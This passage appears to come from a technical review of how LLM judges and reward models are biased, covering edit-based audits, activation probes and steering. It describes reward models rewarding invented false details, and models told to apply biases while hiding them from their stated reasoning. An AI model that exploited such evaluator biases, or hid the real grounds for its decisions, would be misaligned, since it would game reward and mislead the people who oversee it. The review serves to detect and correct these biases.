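The triple spaces have a large effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gain of 1.2 raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 77%. Wang and colleagues then tested the triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect was clearly positive on 11, clearly negative on seven and unclear on two, ranging from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average across topics was only about +0.07, so an audit that pooled the topics would probably have missed the effect.

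The unsourced quotations led the researchers to write a broader attribute by hand, covering specific, subtly false details about the made-up event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52, but the judge preferred the edited answers only 15.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that preferences like this may partly explain earlier findings that training on human feedback makes models more convincing without making them more accurate.

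Training may not pass on every bias, though. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, and a model that never writes them can't be rewarded for them. Invented details are probably a greater risk because language models already produce them.

### Weights that differ between domains

If a preference depends on the topic, a single number for each concept can be misleading. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, address this with a hierarchical regression. A language model identifies concepts that distinguish chosen from rejected answers and represents the answers as vectors of these concepts. The regression then predicts the choice from the vectors. In a model of this kind, concept $k$ has the weight

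$$w_k+u_{k,d}$$

in domain $d$, where $w_k$ is shared by all domains and $u_{k,d}$ is specific to one. For Skywork-V2-8B, the shared weight for lists would be close to zero and the weight specific to how-to guides would be large.

Calderon and colleagues applied their method to eight domains and twelve sources of preferences, including people, judges and reward models, and it predicted choices better than the baselines. When they used the concepts that explained a judge's choices to guide a language model's writing, the judge consistently preferred the resulting answers. This suggests that the concepts together influence the verdict, but it doesn't show which of them do. The guided answers may also have improved in other ways. Calderon and colleagues also told judges which concepts explained people's choices, and the judges became better at predicting those choices.

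### What the reference judge hides

The search by Wang and colleagues can only find biases that the reference judge doesn't share. Ending an answer to a Python question with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9, one of the most statistically certain effects in the study. But the judge preferred the answer with the phrase 50% of the time, so the phrase doesn't count as a bias. Wang and colleagues also didn't report lists in how-to guides as a bias, although lists raised the reward by 2.30. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, may also favor lists there, or most of the sampled answers may already have contained them. Soumik found that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, strongly preferred markdown, so it's plausible that the judge and the reward model both favor formatting.

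Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable and aligned with human values, and they print examples so that readers can see that the reported attributes are undesirable. This is a good reply to the worry that a reported bias is actually desirable, but it doesn't help with biases that the search discards because both models have them.

*BiasScope* uses questions with known right answers, so it doesn't need a reference judge. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites wrong answers to include one of seven familiar biases, and the judge chooses between each rewritten answer and the right one. When the judge picks a wrong answer, it has to explain why and then elaborate on its explanation. From this, the teacher names the bias that may be responsible. It then adds each new bias to the wrong answers in a separate benchmark, JudgeBench. If this increases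 the judge's errors, the bias joins the list for the next round.

The method found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven open models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate rose from 41.7% to an average of 52.5% across its 29 biases.

The test is weak because any increase in errors is enough to pass. If an edit had no systematic effect, small random changes would still push the error rate up about half the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced the most biases (48), but its error rate was already 48.6% before any edits, which is close to guessing, so some of its biases may well be noise. The reported averages are also likely to be too high, because they come from the same benchmark used to choose which biases to keep.

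### What else an edit changes

If a rewriter changes more than the attribute, the evaluator may be responding to the other changes. Wang and colleagues told their rewriters to make minimal edits and keep the approximate length, then checked the results. For 16 of the 17 attributes, over 90% of the edited answers contained the attribute. Given an original and its edited version and asked for the main difference, a model named the attribute, or something very close to it, in 93% of cases, but it may have left out other changes.

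Using three rewriters was a useful precaution. In answers about ideas for TikTok videos, changing short bullet points to long ones raised the reward by 6.37 when gpt-5-mini did the editing, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two, so this candidate failed. The search used only gpt-5-mini, so it favours attributes that gpt-5-mini happens to add in a way that raises the reward. Edits by gpt-5-mini gave the largest gain for 12 of the 17 finalists, compared with about six expected by chance.

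The three rewriters can still share a side effect, such as making the answer longer. Many of the original answers were bare refusals. In one example, the answer to a question about chemtrails was "I can't help with that", and the edit added a sentence suggesting a mental health professional in case of distress, which took the answer from 5 words to 18. The reward model may score a fuller refusal higher than a curt one, whatever the extra sentence is about. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length would help show whether the score depends on the suggestion or just on the fuller answer. The triple-space edits don't have this problem, since they leave the words unchanged.

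To save money, Wang and colleagues generally compared an edited answer with the original, without the second rewrite that Reber and colleagues use to cancel the side effects of rewriting.

Length is also a concern in *BiasScope*. Its researchers cut the edited answers back to roughly their original length and argue that length isn't the main cause of the extra errors. Their figures suggest that it may be:

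| Judge | Original errors | After adding biases | After cutting to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |

Cutting the answers removes 86% of the increase for Llama and 93% for Mistral. It may also remove the biased content or leave an answer unfinished, so these percentages probably overstate how much of the increase is due to length. Even so, the remaining increases are only 3.0 percentage points for Llama and 1.4 for Mistral.

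An edit can make a wrong answer right. A model compared the answers and classified 6.6% of the "wrong" ones as agreeing with the right answer before editing and 8.5% afterwards, which is too small a rise to explain the extra errors. This was more common among edits that led a judge to choose wrongly. To build JudgeBench-Pro, the researchers kept 1,341 edited pairs on which Qwen3-32B chose the wrong answer in both orders. Human reviewers then removed 163 of these pairs (12%) because the two answers agreed.

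*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests proposed biases by editing answers in both directions. Given two answers with different rewards, the method proposes an attribute that only the higher-scoring answer has. A rewriter adds the attribute to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. If the rewriter also improves every answer it edits, both rewards will tend to rise and the explanation will fail. But the test doesn't control for side effects that reverse along with the attribute. For example, adding a caveat makes an answer longer and removing one makes it shorter, so the explanation that the reward model favors caveats could pass both tests even if the model responds only to length.

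### What the proposer expects

A language model used to propose biases may suggest those often discussed in its training data, such as length bias and flattery, and miss others. Wang and colleagues tested their proposer by building biases into a reward model. They chose three attributes that a simple text search can detect: an affirmative opening such as "Sure", markdown headings, and lists. They used two copies of the same reward model. When an answer had the attribute, they added a fixed bonus to its score in one copy and subtracted it in the other, with random noise added. They then checked whether the proposer suggested the attribute.

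It often did so even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. If the proposer names lists when the scores contain almost no information about lists, it is probably relying more on its expectations than on the scores. The researchers also conclude that it doesn't only propose attributes that separate high-scoring from low-scoring answers. All three attributes are commonly suspected biases, so the test provides little evidence of how often the proposer would find a bias that nobody has written about.

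The proposer did best when the sampled answers included a fair share both with and without the attribute. These success rates are imprecise because each setting had only ten trials. For example, eight successes out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 94%. The test also covers only the first round of proposals, not the later variations that led from typos to triple spaces.

A proposer's expectations do more harm by making it miss biases than by making it guess wrong, because later tests can discard bad guesses. He et al. tried to change those expectations by training the proposer on the evaluator's responses. They first trained small models to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. The trained models then proposed several explanations for each pair of answers, and the researchers ran the two-way editing test on each one. Further training made the models more likely to produce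 explanations that passed than ones that failed. The table shows the share of explanations that passed in both directions on 300 new pairs, with three explanations per pair and Qwen3-4B as the proposer.

| Reward model | GPT-4o | After imitation | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

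Feedback helps, but more than half of the explanations still fail, even though all are meant to be plausible readings of the pair. A fluent explanation of a verdict is therefore weak evidence until someone tests it.

From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the method identified six possible biases, including padding, polished or technical language, repeating the user's context, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. The proposer's training data already covered some of these. He and colleagues had included edited pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues to cover more biases, and those pairs target length and jargon, among other things.

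The researchers also added the six biases to rejected answers and retrained the reward model on the results. This raised its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, from 70.2% to 78.7%, while retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. The advantage over ordinary data was larger on JudgeBiasBench, where the targeted data raised the score from 69.0% to 74.5% and ordinary data raised it to 70.1%.

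### Biases missing from the stated reasoning

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, look for factors that change a model's decisions but don't appear in its reasoning. They studied hiring, loan and university admission decisions rather than judgements of answers, but their statistical design would suit judges too. The proposer sees 30 inputs and none of the decisions, and the researchers test each attribute it suggests on between 766 and 2,500 inputs. For every input, a rewriter makes one version with more of the attribute and one with less. McNemar's test then uses only the pairs in which the two versions get different decisions. If 100 of 2,500 pairs of loan decisions differ, with 68 favouring the version with more of the attribute and 32 favouring the version with less, the net effect is just 1.4 percentage points, but the p-value is about 0.0003. A Bonferroni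 correction accounts for the number of attributes. The pipeline also tests in stages, with a very strict threshold at first, so that it can stop early without producing more false positives, which saves about a third of the cost.

To check the reasoning, another model reads what was written for the same changed decisions, and the pipeline discards an attribute if the reasoning cites it as a justification in more than 30% of them. One result that passed this check was that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. If judges behave the same way, methods that rely on their explanations, such as Arnaudo and colleagues', could miss such biases.

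Arcuschin and colleagues also instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply biases and either hide them or state them openly. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly discarded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the model checking the reasoning misclassified ordinary financial terms as mentions of the bias.

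## Reading bias from a judge's activations

Editing an answer can show what changes a judge's verdict, but not what the judge computed to reach it. Probes on the judge's activations can reveal some of that computation. For example, a probe might predict which answer people prefer, or whether the prompt contains a misleading cue.

### Probes that agree with people more than the verdict does

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes to pick the better of two texts. They wrote two versions of the judge's verdict themselves. After a prompt containing both egg answers, one version would end "the more helpful answer is Choice 1" and the other "the more helpful answer is Choice 2". They recorded the activations at the final "1" and "2", which we can call $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

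Both copies contain the same question and answers, so most of their content cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference between the words "1" and "2" would remain, so the researchers first subtracted the average activations, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, for each ending:

$$d=\big(\phi(x^+)-\mu^+\big)-\big(\phi(x^-)-\mu^-\big)$$

What is left should mostly reflect which ending fits the two answers better. The supervised probe is a logistic regression, $\sigma(w\cdot d)$, trained on human choices. The unsupervised probe is the first principal component of $d$. It needs no labels, but it assumes that the largest remaining variation in $d$ reflects which ending is better. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so someone still has to work out which direction means "Choice 1 is better".

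Maiya and colleagues tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, on three datasets about the quality of summaries and stories and three about common sense. For comparison, they prompted each model in both orders and averaged its probabilities. The unsupervised probes did better than prompting for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Within a family, a small model's probe almost always beat a much larger model's own answers. Supervised probes did better still, and with 5,000 labelled examples they beat Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on the same number.

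The supervised and unsupervised probes differed in how well they transferred to new tasks. Maiya and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.1 70B on one dataset and tested them on the others, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. After training on news summaries from SummEval, the supervised probe scored 0.78 at choosing the more consistent ending to a short story, while the unsupervised probe scored 0.99. The unsupervised directions from the six datasets were mostly similar, whereas the supervised ones were close to perpendicular. The researchers suggest that training on labels leads a probe to rely on features specific to one task. If so, a supervised probe could also learn to rely on a feature that happens to correlate with the labels, such as length.

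A probe that beats the verdict shows that the verdict could be better, but not which bias, if any, is to blame.

### Answers built to mislead a judge

Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for this gap on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better. Averaged over both answer orders, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time. Thirty-six of the judges did worse than chance, although the median judge scored 89% on the easy part. Agreement was higher before averaging, at 48.3%, because position bias had been hiding some of the length bias.

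The researchers trained two probes for each judge on activations from the point where it is about to name its choice. The first, the lens probe, uses one number per layer, which is the verdict the judge would give if that layer were the last. For a judge with 40 layers, this probe has only 41 parameters. The second uses 48 principal components of the activations. On examples held out of training, the lens probe agreed with the human labels 75.8% of the time, and the second probe agreed 84.6% of the time.

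Without a trained probe, the layer-by-layer verdicts on these pairs were wrong at every depth, and averaging them across layers gave 46.1%. These results don't suggest that the judges reached the right answer and then overrode it. The activations contain information about the right answer, but no layer holds it in the form that the judge uses for verdicts, and finding it takes human labels.

Since most of the judges scored below 50%, a probe trained on those labels could have improved on the judges just by learning to reverse their verdicts. Reversal seems to explain only a small part of the gain. In a related comparison, a probe on the final layer alone scored 58.2%, while one that also used the middle layers scored 73.8%.

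### How much of the gain is length

A rule that always prefers the shorter answer scores 79.9% on adversarial LLMBar, so a probe that had learned only length would also score well. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran several controls to rule this out.

| Method on adversarial LLMBar | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, both orders averaged | 45.6% |
| Always prefer the shorter answer | 79.9% |
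| Probe on activations | 84.6% |
| Probe after removing nine surface features | 68.6% |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |
| Probe, on pairs balanced for length | 68.4% |
| Judge's verdict, on pairs balanced for length | 48.2% |

To remove the surface features, they used a regression to estimate how the probe's inputs vary with length, position, formatting and other measurable properties. They then subtracted those estimates and trained the probe on what was left. For example, if one input rose by 0.2 for every extra 100 words, they would subtract that rise. The probe still reached 68.6%.

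Shuffling the human labels, which left nothing real to learn, lowered the probe's score to 50.7%. The probe trained on real labels beat the one trained on shuffled labels for all 50 judges.

The remaining control uses a subset of pairs on which length doesn't favour either answer. It gives the fairest estimate of the gap between the probe and the verdict, because both are tested on the same pairs. On this subset, the probe's advantage is about 20 percentage points, compared with 39 on the full set, so roughly half of the full-set advantage seems to depend on length.

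The other half could still come from unmeasured surface properties, such as a confident tone. On four benchmarks, removing length alone gave results within half a point of those from removing all nine features. Removing all nine therefore controlled for little more than length, so the evidence that the probe measures quality is weaker than the number of features suggests.

### The surface-confound score

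Mukherjee and Sitaram wanted to predict where a probe would help, so they computed a surface-confound score for each benchmark. The score is the accuracy, on held-out pairs, of a classifier given only the lengths of the two answers. A score of 0.5 means that length doesn't help predict the human label, and 1 means that length alone predicts it perfectly. The table lists the score for eight benchmarks, with average agreement across the 50 judges.

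| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
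| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between the score and the lens probe's gain over the one-order verdict is 0.90. A correlation this strong would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out, and adjusting for the judges' accuracy doesn't change it.

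Part of the lens probe's gain comes from using both orders of each pair rather than from reading activations. Averaging the verdict over both orders accounts for 4.8 of the 11.7 points that the probe gains on average. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the probe does slightly worse than this averaging.

The correlation has two possible explanations. Mukherjee and Sitaram's explanation is that misleading surface features harm judges' verdicts most, while the judges' activations keep better information. The other is that the probe learns to read length from the activations. It can do this wherever length predicts the label, because the probe and the length classifier learn from the same benchmark's labels. The correlation would probably be high even if the probe read only length. On RewardBench 2, length alone beats the activation probe by about five points.

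The probes' poor transfer is consistent with their relying on features specific to one benchmark. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 29 points on RewardBench 2, and probes trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth beat the verdict in only one of eight cases. A probe that tracked quality in general should do better, as Maiya and colleagues' unsupervised probes did on their datasets.

The score still helps show when a probe is worth training. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest, as a rule of thumb, that averaging the two orders is enough when the score is below 0.75. They compared methods using 256 human labels for each of six judges on four benchmarks. The lens probe averaged 68.2%, compared with 61.7% for a prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position. All of that advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2.

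However, the score can't be used to detect length bias, because it describes the benchmark's labels and researchers can compute it without running a judge.

### No advantage on rubric scoring

If probes help because surface features such as length and order sway a judge's comparisons, they shouldn't help when the judge scores one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this prediction on two datasets of answers in Indian languages that people had scored against a rubric. They used 80 human scores from each dataset, with 50 judges on one and 44 on the other. As they predicted, the probes gave no advantage.

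But the judges' own scores also had almost no correlation with the human scores, averaging −0.006 on one dataset and 0.013 on the other. The probes' correlations were 0.017 and −0.053. We would see the same result if the judges couldn't assess these answers, or if the human scores were too noisy to predict. A rubric task on which judges agree moderately well with people would be a much better test. Mukherjee and Sitaram also acknowledge that another group improved single-answer scores by combining information from several layers.

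### Matched answers with seven kinds of cue

The probes described so far are used to find the right answer. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for bias by comparing a judge's activations on an answer with and without a misleading cue.

They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, including tests of maths, medicine, common sense and social reasoning, and had six models write the answers. They then made 14 versions of each answer, a favourable and an unfavourable one for each of seven types of cue. The table shows how each version changed the average score given by Llama 3.1 8B, which was 5.84 out of 10 for the original answers.

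| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer opinion | Note that most reviewers rated it highly | −0.46 | Note that few reviewers did | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | Note that an LGBTQ+ advocate wrote it | −0.19 | Note that a known extremist wrote it | −0.94 |
| Citations | Invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
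| Revision | Note that it was carefully revised | +0.77 | Note that nobody has reviewed it | −0.57 |
| Source | Label "GPT-4" | +0.01 | Label "GPT-2" | −0.38 |
| Tone | Scholarly wording | +0.17 | Emotional wording | −0.07 |

All seven judges in the study penalised unfavourable cues more than they rewarded favourable ones. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 (Qwen3-14B), while favourable ones raised it by between 0.02 and 0.24. Even these small rises overstate the effect, because they leave out the two favourable cues that lowered scores. With all seven favourable cues included, the rise for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.07 instead of 0.24. The difference was not simply due to scores reaching the top of the scale, because it persisted with a stricter prompt that brought average scores down from about 8.5 to about 5.5.

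Xu and colleagues compare this to negativity bias in people. The peer opinion notes suggest another explanation, since even praise lowered the score. Suppose that any such note costs an answer $c$ points, and that its content adds or subtracts $e$:

$$-c+e=-0.46,\qquad -c-e=-1.56$$

This gives $c=1.01$ and $e=0.55$. On this simple model, the judge responds equally strongly to good and bad reviews but also lowers the score when the answer contains any note about reviewers. The revision notes fit the model too, since they moved the score by similar amounts in both directions, which implies almost no penalty for the note itself. A neutral note, saying only that reviewers had rated the answer, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

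The researchers checked that the cues left quality unchanged by having people compare original and altered answers for six of the seven cue types. The average ratings were all close to "equivalent". But the raters saw both versions and could tell that little besides the cue had changed. For a judge that saw only one version, a note that the answer's claims have no cited support could be reasonable evidence against it. The judges may have had little other evidence, because the printed prompts have a slot for the answer but not for the question.

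### Estimating a bias direction

Xu and colleagues examined the activations of three judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the activations in every layer at the last position of each prompt. To find a bias direction, they kept only pairs in which the cue had moved the score at least two points the expected way, then used two methods to estimate the direction.

One approach subtracts the original answer's activations from the altered answer's and summarises the differences, for example by their average or first principal component. The other trains a classifier to separate original answers from the altered answers whose activations lie furthest from them, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction.

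The researchers tried three versions of each approach. Directions from the same approach were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different approaches had similarities of 0.55 to 0.65. This is far above the 0 or so expected for random directions, but some agreement was inevitable because both approaches used the same altered answers.

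Representing a cue's effect as a single direction is also a simplification. For the five cues the researchers analysed in Llama 3.1 8B, the first principal component explained 39% to 47% of the variation in how the activations changed, and the first five together explained 84% to 89%. After they mathematically aligned the three judges' activations, directions for the same cue were only partly shared, with similarities of 0.47 to 0.62, so a direction found in one judge can't simply be used in place of another's.

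### A separable cue is not yet a bias

When Xu and colleagues plotted the activations, the original answers formed a tight cluster and most of the altered ones lay far from it. A classifier could tell original answers from those with unfavourable cues (AUC 0.97), and it could do so even when the score hadn't changed.

This is no surprise, because a judge that reads a note about reviewers will represent the note in its activations even if it then ignores it. When the researchers coloured the points in their plots by score, the colours didn't match the clusters. They take this as evidence that the clusters reflect bias rather than scores in general, but it more directly suggests that the clusters reflect the presence of a cue.

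Selecting cases with large score changes doesn't solve the problem, because each altered answer is still compared with an original that has no cue. The resulting direction can therefore include everything the cue changed, even what doesn't affect the score. Among answers with the same cue, comparing those that lost points with those that didn't would be more informative.

Predicting which answers will lose points is a better test of whether the directions are related to bias. Xu and colleagues measured how far each prompt's activations lay along the bias directions in each layer. They then trained a logistic regression on six benchmarks to predict whether an answer's score would be at least one point lower than the original answer's. The AUC was 0.82 on the other three benchmarks, compared with 0.87 on new questions from the first six. When they held out a different three, the AUC was between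 0.80 and 0.83. GPT-4o-mini, which read only the text of each answer, scored 0.63 on the whole test set and 0.62 on the three unseen benchmarks.

That comparison favors the activations because the regression was trained on this judge's past scores and GPT-4o-mini was not. A text classifier trained on the same scores would be a fairer baseline.

The benchmarks were new, but the seven types of cue were not. Some cues cost far more points than others, so a predictor could do well just by recognising the cue. Suppose there were two equally common cues, one of which lowered the score 80% of the time and the other 20%. A predictor that only knew which cue was present would have an AUC of

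$$0.8\times0.8+\tfrac12\,(0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8)=0.80$$

The first term covers comparisons in which the answer that lost points has the harmful cue and the other has the harmless one. The second gives half credit when both have the same cue. So an AUC of 0.82 is possible without any information about why one answer with a given cue loses points and another doesn't. To rule this out, the researchers could report the AUC within each type of cue, or hold out one type from training.

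The prediction also does not depend much on the bias directions. On the full test set, a logistic regression on ordinary principal components had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for one on the bias directions.

### Predicting position flips

Xu and colleagues' judges scored one answer at a time, so their study provides no evidence about position bias. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) studies this bias by using linear probes on activations from just before the verdict to predict whether swapping the answers will change the winner. The probes worked for all four judges tested. They beat the paper's combined baseline on JudgeBench and carried over to MT-Bench without further training.

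This is an encouraging result for a bias that behavioural tests have firmly established. But Shi and colleagues' swap tests suggest that judges change their verdicts more often when two answers are close in quality. A probe might therefore be detecting that the answers are similar in quality rather than that the judge prefers one position. One way to check is to test whether the probe also predicts which position the judge will favour. The paper reports only that the activations carry a predictive signal, not that the judge uses it.

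### Decodable, influential and used

The egg answers help show how much Mukherjee and Sitaram's three claims differ. Suppose a judge prefers the long answer to the short one.

Length is decodable if a probe can predict from the judge's activations which answer is longer. This test is easy to pass, because almost any model that has read both answers could carry this information, even one that doesn't use it to judge them.

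Length information influences the verdict if changing the activations that carry it changes the verdict. But the change may push the activations into a state they would never reach on an ordinary prompt.

The judge used length if information about length contributed to its verdict on the two egg answers without any intervention. People usually mean this when they say a judge chose an answer because it was longer. A behavioural test can show that length affects the verdict, but not that the judge used the particular direction a probe found.

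The probe results above support only the first claim. Xu and colleagues say that their steering experiments show a way to control scores, which may not be how cues normally affect them. Decoding a property accurately doesn't even guarantee that the probe's direction influences the judge. When Maiya and colleagues removed their probes' directions from five judges, the judges' performance on MT-Bench hardly changed.

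## Changing a judge's activations to test what causes its verdicts

To find out what a verdict depends on, researchers change a judge's activations partway through a run, let the remaining layers finish as usual, and check whether the verdict changes.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a direction to the activations at one layer:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $v$ is a direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Suppose there were only two activations, $h=(1,2)$, and the friendliness direction were $v=(0.6,0.8)$. The component of $h$ along $v$ would be $0.6+1.6=2.2$. Steering with $\alpha=0.5$ changes the activations to $(1.3,2.4)$ and raises that component to 2.7. If a judge that preferred the short egg answer now prefers the chatty one, a small increase along this direction was enough to change its verdict.

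Ablation removes the direction instead:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

In the example, this subtracts $2.2v=(1.32,1.76)$ and leaves $(-0.32,0.24)$, whose projection onto the direction is 0. Researchers can also ablate a whole component, such as an attention head, by setting its output to zero. If a bias shrinks after an ablation, it depended at least partly on what they removed.

Suppose we run the judge with the egg answers swapped and patch activations from that run into the original one. If the verdict changes, those activations contain enough information to decide it. The judge produced them on an ordinary prompt, whereas steering with a large $\alpha$ can create activations that no prompt would produce.

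All three need a control, because a large enough disturbance anywhere might change a verdict. The usual controls are a random direction of the same length or an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

### Where the verdict forms

Mukherjee and Sitaram used patching to find the layer at which a judge's verdict is settled. For each of 41 judges, they ran the prompt with the two answers swapped, then copied the activations at the last prompt position into the original run at one of ten depths. They looked for the earliest depth at which this changed the verdict on more than half of the pairs.

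The median judge reached this point 58% of the way through its layers. The lens probe, which reads the verdict directly from a layer, gave the final answer only after 91% of the layers. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the patching effect appeared before the lens probe gave the final answer. The middle layers therefore seem to contain what later layers turn into a verdict, but in a form that the lens probe doesn't detect. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, the decisive point came much later, after 90% to 100% of the layers.

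These depths are approximate because the researchers tested only 8 to 12 pairs per judge, at ten depths that are far apart. They also patched only the last position, so a judge could have compared the answers earlier, at other positions, before the result reached the end of the prompt.

### Steering scores up and down

Xu and colleagues steered a Llama 3.1 8B judge with the bias directions they had estimated from answers with and without misleading cues. They added a direction while the judge scored answers without a cue, to see whether this would reproduce the bias. They also subtracted it while the judge scored answers whose scores the cue had lowered by at least two points, to see whether this would restore the original scores.

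They looked for the strongest effect for which at least 93% of the judge's outputs were valid scores and the ranking of the answers changed no more than it did when a cue was added to the text.

The table shows how far each intervention moved the scores, measured as the average distance that scores must move to turn the original distribution into the new one. If every answer lost two points, the distance would be 2.

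| Cue | Cue added to the text | Its own direction | Directions for other cues | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few reviewers liked it | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Written by an extremist | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| "Citation needed" marks | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Shortened answer | 0.61 | 1.46 | – | 0.19 |
| Nobody has reviewed it | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Carefully revised (favourable) | 0.38 | 0.85 | – | 0.14 |

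Adding a direction moved scores about twice as far as adding the cue, so steering at these strengths exaggerates the bias. Subtracting the direction removed 62% of the shift caused by citation marks, 61% of that caused by reviewers' opinions and 52% of that caused by the note that nobody had reviewed the answer. Rewriting the text to remove the cue reduced the shift by only 9% to 15%.

The effect of random directions was 6 to 11 times smaller by the researchers' own figures, although they describe it as at least an order of magnitude smaller. Only the figure for the reviewers' note is above ten times. The gap is still large, but random directions are a weak control because, among thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to anything the judge uses, including whatever sets the score.

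Directions for other cues are a stricter control. They moved scores 39% to 45% as far as the cue's own direction did, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the cues' representations partly overlap. All four cues in this test lower scores, so the shared part could be a general direction for "lower score".

The measured gap between the effects of a cue's own direction and the others may also be overstated. The researchers tuned the layer and strength for the cue's own direction, then reused them for the others. For citations, the score shift of 1.62 came from a direction based on a classifier's weights, while the swapped directions came from principal components. The best principal component for citations moved scores by only 0.84, not much more than the 0.71 for the swapped directions.

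A bigger problem is that five of the six largest effects came from steering the judge's last layer, and the sixth came from steering the layer before. Activations at this stage are about to become a score. Because the directions came from pairs with large score differences, a last-layer direction will partly represent the difference between, say, a 7 and a 5. Adding it would lower the score regardless of what caused the original drop.

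Results from earlier layers are more informative. At layer 15 of 32, changing activations along a direction for reviewers' opinions moved scores by 1.74, about as much as the note itself did. This took a strength of 5.7, compared with 75.75 in the last layer, and the judge still had half of its layers left to turn the change into a score.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that changing their directions is enough to change biased scoring, but that the judge may not normally use those directions to produce the bias. Subtracting the directions while the judge scores answers that have no cue would help test this. If those scores rose as much as the scores of answers with the cue, the directions would control scores in general, and subtracting them would offset the bias without removing its cause.

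### Why order matters to a transformer

The architecture of language models partly explains position bias. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that only two operations in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, depend on where a text appears.

Causal attention lets each word draw on earlier words but not on later ones, so a judge can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. Position encoding indicates how far apart two words are. With the most common type, rotary encoding, attention tends to weaken with distance.

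To separate the effects of causal attention and rotary position encoding, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. They then blocked attention between documents, left the position encoding intact, and repeated the test. From the difference, they concluded that causal attention generally favours distant text and rotary encoding generally favours nearby text.

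In a judge's prompt, the first answer is further from the verdict than the second, so the two operations would favour different answers. This could help explain why Shi and colleagues found judges that favoured the first answer on one benchmark and the second on another. But the evidence comes from tasks where models find facts in documents, and nobody has shown that the same balance determines which answer a judge prefers.

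Wang, Zhang and colleagues also built PINE, a method that changes both operations. It lets each answer attend to the other, then assigns their positions by how much attention they receive when the position encoding is left out. No step uses the original order, so the researchers could prove that swapping the answers cannot change the output. On pairs of reasoning answers from RewardBench, PINE raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. With PINE, Llama 3 70B did better than two versions of GPT-4.

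The proof covers order but not labels, so a judge that tends to choose "A" could still do so if each answer keeps its label when it moves. With only two answers, running the judge in both orders and averaging is a simple alternative that needs no access to the model's internals. PINE's advantage is greater with many items, because the number of possible orders grows very quickly.

### Attention heads that carry position bias

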